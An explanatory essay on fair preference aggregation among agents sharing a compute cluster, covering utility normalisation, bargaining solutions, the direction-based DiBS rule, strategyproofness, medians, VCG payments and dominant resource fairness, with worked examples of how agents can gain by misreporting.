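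*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) states that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but that later writers have proved the theorem in many other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion also holds approximately for a mediator that nearly respects the agents' shared preferences.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. On the cluster, different weights can still lead to any setting between 0 and 1, just as different units did. The weights have no meaning apart from the scores, because doubling an agent's scores and halving its weight leaves every decision the same. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that observers can often separate weights from scores, but only if they give up the expected-utility framework.

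Agents that act separately, without a mediator, also need to agree on the weights to avoid missing a Pareto improvement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves this for agents whose scores are sums of what each agent contributes. Suppose A weighs both agents' scores equally, while B counts its own score double. After each has made its best choice, A can still give up one small unit of its own score to raise B's by one, and B can give up one unit to raise A's by two. If both do so, A gains one unit overall and B's score is unchanged.

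### Two ways to fill in the weights

A normalisation rescales each agent's scores by a fixed rule so that the mediator can add them. Range normalisation sets every agent's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Maximising the resulting total is called relative utilitarianism. Variance normalisation instead gives every agent's scores the same variance (average squared distance from the mean). The mediator does this by dividing each agent's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

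Suppose three agents must choose between X, Y and Z. Their scores already run from 0 to 1:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, range normalisation | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Total, variance normalisation | 4.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Y wins under both rules. But if Agent 1 pretends that Y is as bad as Z by reporting (1, 0, 0), the totals under range normalisation become 1.9, 1.7 and 1.0, and Agent 1's favourite option, X, wins.

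Variance normalisation partly corrects for this lie. The false scores are more spread out than the true ones, so the rule shrinks them by about 13% relative to the honest report. The totals are now 4.1, 3.9 and 2.4, so X still wins.

Agent 1 needs to know something about the other agents to lie safely. If Agent 3's scores were (0, 0.8, 1), honest reports under range normalisation would give Y 2.1 and Z 2.0, so Y would win. The same lie would then cut Y's total to 1.5, and Z, Agent 1's worst option, would win. If Agent 3's preferences leaked, they would therefore help Agent 1 decide when to lie.

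*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual reasons for normalising utilities. Normalising removes the effect of arbitrary units and gives each agent something like one vote. It also blocks the crudest manipulation, in which an agent multiplies all its scores by a thousand to get whatever it wants.

Aziz adds a guarantee that doesn't require comparing agents. If an outcome achieves 90% of the highest possible normalised total, no other outcome can give every agent more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times its current score, because the total would then exceed the maximum. The guarantee still holds if each agent multiplies its scores by any positive number.

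Other rules look just as even-handed as range normalisation. Sen pointed out that one could instead set each agent's worst option to 0 and make its scores add up to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, try to choose between the rules by asking which one gives everyone an equal say. They mainly consider one person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right, but the problem has the same form. They define "equal say" in two ways, and variance normalisation is the only rule they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both. Treutlein explains that variance normalisation makes each participant equally likely to change the winning option, given strong assumptions about how little anyone knows in advance.

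Stuart Armstrong worked on the question with the same three philosophers but concluded in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that range normalisation had the best formal properties. Still, it seemed odd to him that the worst option should matter so much, and he thought this might invite extortion. If someone adds an option that is as far below Z for Agent 1 as Z is below X, range normalisation halves the differences between Agent 1's scores for X, Y and Z, and so halves Agent 1's influence on the choice between them.

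### Who writes the list of options

The cluster shows that a normalisation can depend heavily on options that the mediator would not choose. Over the settings from 0 to 1, each agent's cost has a range of 1, so range normalisation selects x = 0.5. Now suppose a technical fault rules out every setting above 0.8. The delay agent's cost then runs from 0 to 0.64, a range of 0.64, and the energy agent's runs from 0.04 to 1, a range of 0.96. The mediator now minimises x²/0.64 + (1−x)²/0.96, which gives x = 0.4. The fault removed only settings that the mediator had already rejected, but it moved the result in the delay agent's favour.

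Variance normalisation is also sensitive to how often an option appears. Suppose the list contains the settings 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. By symmetry, the rule selects 0.5. If the energy agent's owner enters the setting 1 three times under different names, the energy agent's scores become less spread out than the delay agent's. The rule therefore gives the energy agent more weight and selects 0.6. The copies don't affect range normalisation because they don't change either agent's best or worst option.

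Copies of an option can arise unintentionally. Armstrong worries that variance normalisation can change its weights when options differ only in a detail that every agent considers irrelevant, such as a proposal's ink colour.

A mediator could avoid some of these problems by normalising over everything the agents might face instead of over today's list of options. MacAskill and colleagues prefer this, partly because normalising each list separately can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With only two options, for example, range normalisation gives 1 to the option each agent prefers and 0 to the other, which amounts to a majority vote. But normalising over everything would require agents with different owners to agree on which situations they might face and how likely each one is.

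### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Peitler and Schlag defend range normalisation by revisiting Arrow's impossibility theorem. They point out that Arrow relied on an unstated condition, menu independence, which requires that removing some options not change the ranking of the rest. They still require the mediator to be consistent about gambles, respect Pareto improvements and ignore the agents' identities, but they relax either menu independence or Arrow's independence condition, which bars the mediator from using preferences about unavailable options.

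Their case against the independence condition uses an example by David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y because they would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If the mediator only counts preferences between x and y, x looks better. To see how little is at stake for the four, the mediator has to know how they regard other possibilities, such as dying themselves.

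The relaxed conditions concern comparable options. An option is comparable if each agent already has another option, or a gamble over other options, that it likes exactly as much. In the version that relaxes menu independence, adding or removing comparable options must not change how the mediator ranks the others. This is enough to fix the weights, as the three-agent example shows:

1. Add three options with scores of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each agent's scores for X, Y and Z already run from 0 to 1, so the new options are comparable, and the ranking of X, Y and Z stays the same.
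2. The new options differ only in which agent gets its best result. A mediator that ignores identities must be indifferent between them.
3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the mediator maximises a weighted sum. The new options are worth w₁, w₂ and w₃, so the three weights are equal.

Variance normalisation fails this test because adding a copy of an existing option can change the result, even though the copy is comparable. The choice between the two normalisations therefore depends partly on whether a mediator should care how many similar options there are.

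Even where money offers a common unit, relative utilitarianism can rank outcomes differently from a sum in dollars. In an example by Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Moving to the single price cuts the students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the single price is better in dollars. As a share of what each group would gain if the good were free, the students' benefit falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults' rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. With equally large groups, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices.

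Peitler and Schlag recommend normalising over the available options in bargaining, and over all possible options in public policy. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each decision could justify almost any choice. On a shared cluster, the owners may disagree about the context. The axioms also take the agents' scores as given, so they do not protect against Agent 1's lie.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

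Adding normalised scores can leave an agent worse off than if it had refused to take part. In an example by Treutlein, two agents each choose between two actions, and each scores 0 if both do what is best for themselves. The compromise selected by variance normalisation gives one agent −1 and the other 3. The two agents' scores have the same range as well as the same variance, so range normalisation selects the same outcome.

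Bargaining theory avoids this by measuring gains from the disagreement point. Let dᵢ be agent i's score if there is no agreement, and uᵢ its score under a proposed outcome. Let mᵢ be the best score it could get from any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than no agreement. The two most common solutions for two agents are:

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains, (u₁−d₁)(u₂−d₂).
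- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same share of their largest possible gain. It selects the Pareto-optimal outcome at which (u₁−d₁)/(m₁−d₁) equals (u₂−d₂)/(m₂−d₂).

If the agents on the cluster reach no agreement, each has a loss of 1. An agreement on x therefore gains the delay agent 1−x² and the energy agent 1−(1−x)², and each can gain at most 1. Both solutions give x = 0.5, where each agent gains 0.75.

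Both solutions are Pareto efficient, symmetric between the agents, and unaffected by each agent's multiplier and constant. If the delay agent multiplies all its costs by 4, including its cost of having no agreement, its gain becomes 4(1−x²). The product of the agents' gains is then four times as large at every setting, so the same setting still maximizes it. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula, the 4 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

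The solutions differ in one further axiom. Nash required that removing options which the rule would not have selected must leave the result unchanged. Together, the four axioms allow only the product rule. When the agents may use lotteries, the proof for two agents is short:

1. Take the outcome with the largest product, and choose units in which each agent gains 1 there.
2. No available outcome has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that mixed in a little of it would have a product above 1.
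3. Now enlarge the set of outcomes to a symmetric one in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the solution is a gain of 1 each.
4. Remove the added outcomes. The solution was available all along, so it stays.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last axiom with monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up worse off when new options appear and the other agent's best possible score doesn't change. When the fault removes the settings above 0.8, the energy agent's largest possible gain falls from 1 to 0.96. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore gives that agent slightly less and moves to 0.48, while the Nash solution stays at 0.5.

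Models of agents who bargain without a mediator also support Nash's solution. Treutlein cites a well-known model in which agents take turns making offers, with a small chance that talks break down after each refusal. As that chance shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

However, the product rule gives an owner a reason to send more agents. Suppose two of three agents have identical preferences, and the group must divide one unit of benefit between those preferences and the third agent's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides it equally, while the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the pair's preferences. Treutlein regards this as a point in favour of the Nash solution, because two of the three agents want the same thing. But an owner can easily copy a software agent, so a mediator would need to know which agents are really separate. A sum of normalised scores has the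 same weakness.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects that both solutions can make a mediator value randomness for its own sake. If two agents want the same indivisible item, both solutions select a coin toss over giving the item to either agent directly. A mediator that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions can't prefer a coin toss to both of its results. Peitler requires that allowing lotteries never rule out an outcome that was best without them. Together with some standard axioms, this requirement singles out a version of relative utilitarianism that maximises the sum of the shares (uᵢ−dᵢ)/(mᵢ−dᵢ).

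Many people consider the coin toss fairer. Peitler replies that its appeal comes from other considerations, such as the value people place on a fair procedure, the need to break ties, or the fear of a biased arbitrator, and assumes that the arbitrator is unbiased. Agents with different owners may not be able to make that assumption. (Which of these solutions is fair is a separate dispute.)

Peitler also describes a way to check claims about the agents' scores. Each agent proposes an outcome and states what share of its own best possible gain each agent would get from it. If the proposals differ, the one with the larger total of stated shares is tested by letting any agent reject it in favour of a lottery. The lottery gives that agent its favourite outcome with a probability equal to the share stated for it, and no agreement otherwise.

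On the cluster, the delay agent might propose x = 0.2 and claim shares of 0.96 for itself and 0.6 for the energy agent. The energy agent's true share is 0.36, so it would rather reject the proposal and take a 60% chance of its favourite setting. Honest claims for x = 0.5 would pass the test. But the proof assumes that the agents know each other's preferences, and they may have turned to a mediator to keep those preferences private.

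### Reports that bend the scale

Although both bargaining solutions ignore multipliers and constants, they still respond to the shape of a score. Suppose the delay agent reports a cost of x instead of x², which keeps the order of the settings but doubles the reported cost of x = 0.5. This table shows the settings selected under several changes, with the sum of shares included for comparison:

| Change | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Sum of shares |
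|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delay agent multiplies all its costs by 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Settings above 0.8 disappear | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Delay agent reports x | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Delay agent reports x⁴ | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Reporting x cuts the delay agent's true cost from 0.25 to 0.18 under Nash and 0.15 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The energy agent's cost rises to 0.33 and 0.38, respectively. This lie does not change the outcome under the sum of shares, but an agent can manipulate that rule with other reports, as Agent 1 did. The delay agent could also lie about the disagreement point. If it claimed that every setting above 0.1 was worse for it than no agreement, a mediator that respected this claim could not choose a higher setting.

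Developers can also distort scores unintentionally. If they infer a score from someone's choices between pairs of options, or write a reward function by hand, they may rank the outcomes correctly but get the relative sizes of the gains wrong.

### A mediator that learns only directions

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, propose a rule that ignores these distortions too. Their mediator never sees a score. At each point, it learns only the direction in which each agent would most like to move, as an arrow of length 1. It also needs to know each agent's ideal point. The method, called the direction-based bargaining solution or DiBS, starts somewhere and repeatedly applies this update:

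new x = x + α × the sum, over all agents, of (distance from x to the agent's ideal) × (the agent's preferred direction)

The step size α is a small positive number. For a cost function ℓ, the preferred direction is −∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖, where the gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest.

Suppose the cluster starts at x = 0.8 with α = 0.25. The delay agent's ideal is 0, so it pulls down with strength 0.8. The energy agent's ideal is 1, so it pulls up with strength 0.2. The net pull is −0.6, and the setting moves by a quarter of that, to 0.65. The next step moves it to 0.575, and later steps bring it closer to 0.5, where the pulls balance. Without the distances, the two pulls would be equally strong and cancel at every setting between 0 and 1, so the process would stop wherever it began.

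Gupta and colleagues show that no method that uses only directions can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every case. They use the same two cost functions as in the cluster example, x² and x⁴. An agent with either cost wants to move towards 0 from every other setting, so a mediator that knows only directions must treat the two alike, but the Nash solution is 0.50 for the first cost and 0.60 for the second.

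DiBS is also unaffected by such changes for this reason. If an agent replaces its cost ℓ with g(ℓ), where g is any smooth function with a positive slope, the gradient becomes g′(ℓ)∇ℓ. The positive factor g′(ℓ) changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and the ideal point stays the same, so DiBS takes the same steps as before.

Gupta and colleagues prove several other properties under increasingly strong assumptions:

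- Wherever DiBS settles, the outcome is Pareto stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the agents' gradients is zero. If the costs are strictly convex, so that they curve upwards everywhere, no Pareto improvement remains.
- A resting point exists if the costs are convex, the set of possible outcomes is convex, and all the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie inside that set and not on its edge.
- From any starting point, DiBS converges to the set of resting points if the costs are also smooth and strongly convex, which puts a minimum on how sharply they curve. The steps must shrink over time, but not too quickly.
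- If there is only one resting point, removing other outcomes doesn't change the result.

The last property depends on each agent's ideal setting staying available. If the cluster loses the settings above 0.8, the energy agent's best remaining setting is 0.8, and DiBS moves from 0.5 to 0.4. The theorem's assumption about the edge excludes this case.

DiBS compares distances between outcomes instead of scores, so its results depend on how the mediator measures those distances. Suppose the cluster's operators describe the setting by y = x² instead of x. The ideals are still 0 and 1, but DiBS now selects y = 0.5, which is x of about 0.71. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would stay at x = 0.5 because they depend only on the scores. If the agents must settle several quantities at once, such as processor time and storage space, someone has to decide how many gigabytes count as the same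 distance as one hour.

The update also does not use the disagreement point. Suppose the delay agent could run its jobs elsewhere with a loss of 0.16, so it gains only from settings below 0.4. DiBS would still return 0.5, which gives that agent a loss of 0.25, while the Nash solution would be about 0.22. An agent that uses DiBS therefore needs the right to reject the result.

### Formations and portfolios

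Gupta and colleagues tested DiBS in two simulations. In one, ten agents chose positions on a plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group of five and further from the other group. The costs were not convex, so the convergence theorem did not apply, but DiBS still converged. At first, its formation was broadly similar to those from the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which use the full costs.

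Gupta and colleagues then squared the costs of one group while keeping their signs, which preserved each agent's order of preference. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formations shifted sharply in that group's favour, while the DiBS formation stayed balanced. The invariance theorem predicts the DiBS result, so the experiment mainly shows how unbalanced the other two solutions can become in a less artificial case than x² and x⁴. The researchers judged fairness by eye.

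In the other simulation, a mediator divided a shared fund among 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks on behalf of ten investors. The investors judged returns over periods from five days to eight years and differed in how much risk they would accept. The mediator had to estimate their preferred directions by asking each investor whether one portfolio was better than another. Investors could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

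For each number of stocks, the researchers ran 100 scenarios with 1 to 10,000 questions per investor at every step. The target was the portfolio the mediator would reach with exact directions. They measured error as the final portfolio's distance from the target divided by the starting portfolio's distance from it. The error fell as the number of questions rose, and larger portfolios needed more questions. The median error stayed below 1 even with far fewer questions than stocks, but this means only that the typical result was closer to the target than the starting portfolio was.

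A run could last 1,000 steps, so the most accurate version could ask each investor up to ten million questions. A software agent might answer that many, but a person could not. Each answer also reveals something about the investor's preferences, so the mediator would have to keep the answers secret.

### Claiming a false ideal

The invariance theorem protects DiBS against agents that exaggerate their costs, but not against agents that lie about their ideal points. The following calculation is derived from the update rule, not taken from the paper.

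When the outcome is a single number x, each agent's preferred direction is towards its ideal. Multiplying this direction by the distance to the ideal gives the agent's pull, which equals the ideal minus x. The pulls add up to zero when x is the mean of the ideals.

Suppose one agent's ideal is 0.3 and the other's is 0.9. If both report honestly, DiBS returns 0.6. If the first agent claims an ideal of 0, DiBS returns 0.45, which is half as far from that agent's true ideal as 0.6 is. The other agent ends up 0.45 from its own ideal instead of 0.3.

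The mediator may have no way to detect the lie. If the process starts at 0.6, it moves down towards 0.45 and never goes below 0.3. The lying agent wants to move down at every point on that path, so all its answers about directions are true. Only a question about settings below 0.3 could expose the lie, and the agent can answer that falsely too.

The other agent has the same incentive to claim an ideal of 1. If both lie, the result is 0.5, and neither can do better by changing only its own claim. The same happens for any two ideals on opposite sides of 0.5, so the mediator's choice no longer depends on what the agents actually want.

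## Rules under which honest reporting is safe

A rule is strategyproof if no agent can do better by misreporting than by reporting honestly, whatever the other agents report. Range normalisation is not strategyproof because Agent 1 gained from its lie about Y, and neither is DiBS, because an agent can gain by claiming a false ideal. Checking whether a rule is strategyproof requires no common unit, because it compares an agent's score after an honest report with the same agent's score after a false one.

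*A Note on Relaxation and Rounding in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Fadaei, 2016) contrasts strategyproofness, under which honesty is an agent's best choice whatever the others do, with a weaker standard, under which honesty is best only if the others are honest too. Strategyproofness is useful when agents' preferences become known, because even an agent that knows everything about its partners cannot gain by lying under the rule, although it could use that knowledge against them elsewhere.

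### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few rules are strategyproof. As *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out, their theorem covers every rule that meets these conditions:

- At least three different outcomes can result, given suitable reports.
- Each agent may rank the outcomes in any order.
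- The reports always lead to a single outcome, with no element of chance.

The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, which always choose the favourite outcome of one particular agent.

Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't make honest reporting safe. Suppose an agent could change the outcome from Y to X by reporting larger differences between its scores, without changing their order. An agent that prefers X would then report large differences even if its true ones were small, and an agent that prefers Y would report small differences even if its true ones were large. A deterministic strategyproof rule must therefore ignore how strongly agents prefer one outcome to another. With three options and no limits on preferences, any deterministic replacement for range normalisation would either reward some lie or make one agent a dictator.

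Profitable lies are generally too common to ignore. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random false ranking by a randomly chosen agent benefits that agent with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between only two options.

Honest reporting can be safe if any one of the three conditions is dropped. If there are only two options, nobody gains by voting against their favourite in a majority vote. Randomness helps only a little. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains Gibbard's 1977 result that a strategyproof lottery can only mix rules that each depend on one agent's report or choose between two fixed options. Cases in which the agents' preferences have a known structure are more useful for AI agents.

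### Payments need a shared currency

The usual escape is to charge agents for their influence on the outcome. Suppose again that avoiding one unit of cost is worth 4 credits to the delay agent and 1 to the energy agent. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, works like this:

1. Each agent reports its cost in credits. The mediator minimises the total, 4x² + (1−x)², which gives x = 0.2 as before.
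2. Each agent pays the mediator the cost that its presence imposes on the other. Without the delay agent, the setting would be 1 and the energy agent would have no cost. At 0.2 the energy agent's cost is 0.64, so the delay agent pays 0.64 credits.
3. By the same reasoning, the energy agent pays 0.16 credits.

The delay agent's own cost plus its payment is now 4x² + (1−x)², which is the total that the mediator minimises, so lying can only increase the agent's combined loss. If it claimed that a unit of delay was worth 9 credits, the setting would fall to 0.1 and its combined loss would rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

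This works only if both agents value credits, and value each extra credit equally. Fadaei writes the assumption as u = v − p, where v is the value of the outcome to the agent and p is its payment. An agent with no use for credits loses nothing by paying them, so it can claim any cost it likes. The mediator also adds up the two agents' costs in credits, which treats a credit as worth the same to both. VCG therefore depends on a common unit of value, which many agents lack. Sometimes there is no money to pay with. *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior* (Cheung, 2016) gives the example of colleagues in one company who share computing resources.

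Developers can try to build the payment into an agent's objective. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents report relevance, and the highest reports win a limited number of places. The paper adds a term related to VCG payments to make lies that change the allocation less attractive. It supports the term with audits, because the mediator can check only a few reports directly. Such a term has no effect on an agent whose objective doesn't include it.

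### The median

Suppose three agents on the cluster have ideal settings of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and each always prefers a setting closer to its ideal to one further away on the same side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The mean and the median of the ideals are both 0.6, but they respond differently to a lie by the agent at 0.3:

| What this agent reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
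| 0.3 (honest) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The median is strategyproof for any odd number of agents with single-peaked preferences. The proof is short:

1. Let m be the median when an agent reports honestly. If its ideal is m, it already has its best setting.
2. Suppose its ideal is below m. If it reports any other number below m, the order of the reports around m doesn't change, so the median stays at m.
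3. If it reports m or more, the median either stays at m or rises, which takes it further from the agent's ideal.
4. The same argument applies in reverse to an agent whose ideal is above m.

The proof doesn't use the size of anyone's loss. Unlike DiBS, the median also doesn't depend on how the operators describe the setting. If they use y = x² instead of x, the reported ideals become 0.09, 0.36 and 0.81, and their median, 0.36, still corresponds to x = 0.6.

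With two agents there is no middle report, but the mediator can add a fixed report of its own, called a phantom. If the agents' ideals are 0.3 and 0.9 and the phantom is 0.5, the median is 0.5. DiBS gave the same result when both agents lied, but with the phantom they reach it by reporting honestly.

However, the median ignores strength of preference. Even if a setting of 0.6 would harm the agent at 0.3 ten times as much as the others, the result is still 0.6. The median also does not protect against fake agents. An owner who registers three copies of the agent at 0.3 moves the median of the five reports to 0.3.

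The median is harder to use when several quantities must add up to a fixed total. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies voters who divide a budget among several uses and judge a result by adding up its differences from their own proposal. Averaging the proposals gives these voters, too, a reason to exaggerate. Taking the median for each use separately removes that incentive, but the medians may not add up to the budget. Freeman and others (2021) solved this by adding phantom votes to every use and raising them gradually until the medians add up to the budget.

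The resulting rules are strategyproof but can waste resources. In one example by Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues, two voters divide four units among three uses and propose (4, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The rule returns (2, 1, 1), although neither voter proposed anything for the third use and both would prefer (3, 1, 0).

A small change in what agents may report can eliminate safe rules. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues show that strategyproof phantom rules still exist when both the voters' proposals and the result must be in whole units. If voters may propose fractions of a unit but the result must still be whole, every strategyproof rule that can produce all the possible results is a dictatorship.

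### Medians in AI systems

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the median to training AI models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It shows that existing methods for combining several people's feedback are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one person who disagrees with everyone else can make the trained model almost useless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

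A proof using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also shows that safety can greatly reduce the average reward. With k people and no restriction on their preferences, any strategyproof method (one under which nobody gains by misreporting) will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average.

Their own method assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. It estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median for each feature separately, and allows for errors in the estimates. The method is approximately strategyproof, and the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes. The model approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons both increase. The measure of success averages people's rewards, so it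 assumes that those rewards share a common unit, although taking the median doesn't require one.

Researchers have also had language models invent strategyproof rules. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a rule that places two facilities on a line for five agents. It divides the agents into a left and a right group and puts a facility at the weighted median of each. The rule was strategyproof in the setting the model designed it for, but the paper gives a counterexample with six agents at 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1, where the leftmost three have weight 5 and the others have weight 1.

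Honest reports put the facilities at 1/13 and 12/13. The agent at 10/13 belongs to the left group, where the other two outweigh it. By claiming to be between 11/13 and 12/13, it joins the right group, where it outweighs the other two combined, and the second facility moves to the claimed position, which is closer to the agent's true position than 12/13. The researchers could find this flaw because the model had written the rule as readable code. With a neural network, they would have had only the test results, which showed no gain from lying.

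### Dominant resource fairness

Agents on a cluster usually share several resources. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for agents whose tasks need these resources in fixed proportions. In its standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of agent B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

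An agent's dominant resource is the one of which its task needs the largest fraction of the total. A's task needs 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. B's needs 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is processors. Dominant resource fairness, or DRF, gives both agents the same share of their dominant resources and makes that share as large as possible:

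1. If A runs y tasks and B runs z, equal shares require 2y/9 = z/3, so y = 1.5z.
2. The tasks use y + 3z = 4.5z processors. There are 9, so z = 2 and y = 3.
3. They use 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 GB of memory, which is less than 18.

A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, so each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. If they had split the cluster equally, A could have run only 2.25 tasks and B only 1.5. (Ghodsi and colleagues allow fractions of a task.)

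Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a short proof that lying doesn't pay. Suppose every agent needs some of every resource, and let s be the common share, here two-thirds. A lie can affect s in two ways:

- If s falls or stays the same, the liar gets at most s of any resource. It already had s of its true dominant resource, so it can't run more tasks.
- If s rises, all the other agents get more of every resource. At least one resource had already run out when everyone was honest, so less of that resource is left for the liar, who needs it too.

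The proof uses only the proportions that each agent needs and the fact that each agent prefers to run more tasks, so it doesn't depend on whether one of A's tasks is worth more than one of B's.

The concern about lying is practical. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides by the same group, reports that a search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, and some users ran empty loops to qualify. The slides also compare DRF with a market in which each agent starts with half of every resource and trades at market prices. For tasks like these, the market leads to the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose B claims that its tasks need 2 GB instead of 1:

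| Rule | B's claim | Tasks A can run | Tasks B can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 1 GB (honest) | 3 | 2 |
| DRF | 2 GB | 3 | 2 |
| Market | 1 GB (honest) | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Market | 2 GB | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The market makes fuller use of the cluster but rewards B's lie.

Parkes and colleagues found several limits to DRF. With m resources, the sum of agents' dominant shares under DRF may be only about 1/m of the highest possible sum. Every other strategyproof rule has the same worst case once there are enough agents. If tasks are indivisible, so that half a task is worth nothing, no strategyproof rule can be Pareto efficient and also guarantee each agent at least what it would get from an equal split.

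Agents can also collude when some of them don't need every resource. A group of liars still can't all gain, but one can help another without losing anything itself. In an example with five agents, one agent claims to need a resource it doesn't use, which shuts out a third agent and raises the liar's partner's share from 1/2 to 2/3. An owner who runs both the liar and its partner would benefit.

Sharing over time is harder too. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues show that when agents' demands change from round to round, rules that repeatedly help the worst-off agent lose either strategyproofness or the guarantee that each agent gets what it is entitled to, or both.

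### Measuring instead of asking

Another approach avoids asking agents what they need. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that share the same graphics processors. The agents compete for computation, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. These have different units, but a shortage of any of them slows an agent down. Lee and colleagues therefore measure slowdown, the time an agent takes on the shared system divided by the time it would take alone. An agent that needs 25 minutes for work that would take 10 minutes alone has a slowdown of 2.5.

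The system estimates how long each agent's work would take if it ran alone, using earlier measurements on the same hardware, with average errors below 2%. It then adjusts for how busy the system is and gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind an equal share. Compared with the best existing systems, it reduced the adjusted slowdown of the worst-treated 1% of agents by an average of 44.4%. Its total output was 91.8–127.4% of theirs.

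An agent can't lie about a slowdown that the system measures itself, but its owner can still change what the system measures. The equal-share calculation gives a single share to all the helper agents that one main agent starts, so an owner who started several main agents instead would get several shares. The slowdown also doesn't show how much a delay matters to each owner.

### Budgets of reports

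The median and DRF both ignore strength of preference. If the same agents face many decisions, the mediator can account for how strongly they care by limiting how often each may claim to care strongly. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published 2007) illustrates this with two agents choosing between options a and b. Each agent's score for b minus its score for a is −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely and independent of the other agent's. The goal is to choose the option with the higher total score and toss a coin if there is a tie.

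If there is only one decision, each agent will claim to care strongly, and the rule becomes a plain vote. But suppose there are 100 decisions, and each agent must report −2, −1, 1 and 2 exactly 25 times each. An agent that makes a strong claim on one decision then has one fewer to make on the others.

Suppose an agent truly values option b at 2 on one decision and at 1 on another. If its partner is equally likely to make any of the four possible reports, a report of 2 wins option b with probability 7/8 and a report of 1 wins it with probability 5/8. Honest reports are worth 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 to the agent, while swapping them would be worth 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125. The agent therefore does better by reserving strong claims for the decisions it cares about most. Its partner's scale doesn't matter because the agent is only comparing its own decisions with each other.

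Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for any target rule that is Pareto efficient on average, as long as an agent's scores add up across decisions and its preferences on different decisions are independent. As the number of decisions K grows:

- there is an equilibrium in which agents are almost always honest, and the probability that a decision differs from the target goes to zero;
- an agent that is as honest as its budget allows gets close to its target score whatever the others do;
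- the average scores in every equilibrium approach the target;
- the most that any group of agents can gain by colluding goes to zero.

The agents still have to lie occasionally, because their true preferences won't match the budget exactly. The proportion of forced lies shrinks in line with 1/√K. In the example, it averages about 7% for 100 decisions and 0.7% for 10,000. For bargaining, *A note on linked bargaining* uses a slightly richer set of reports to make the remaining inefficiency shrink exponentially.

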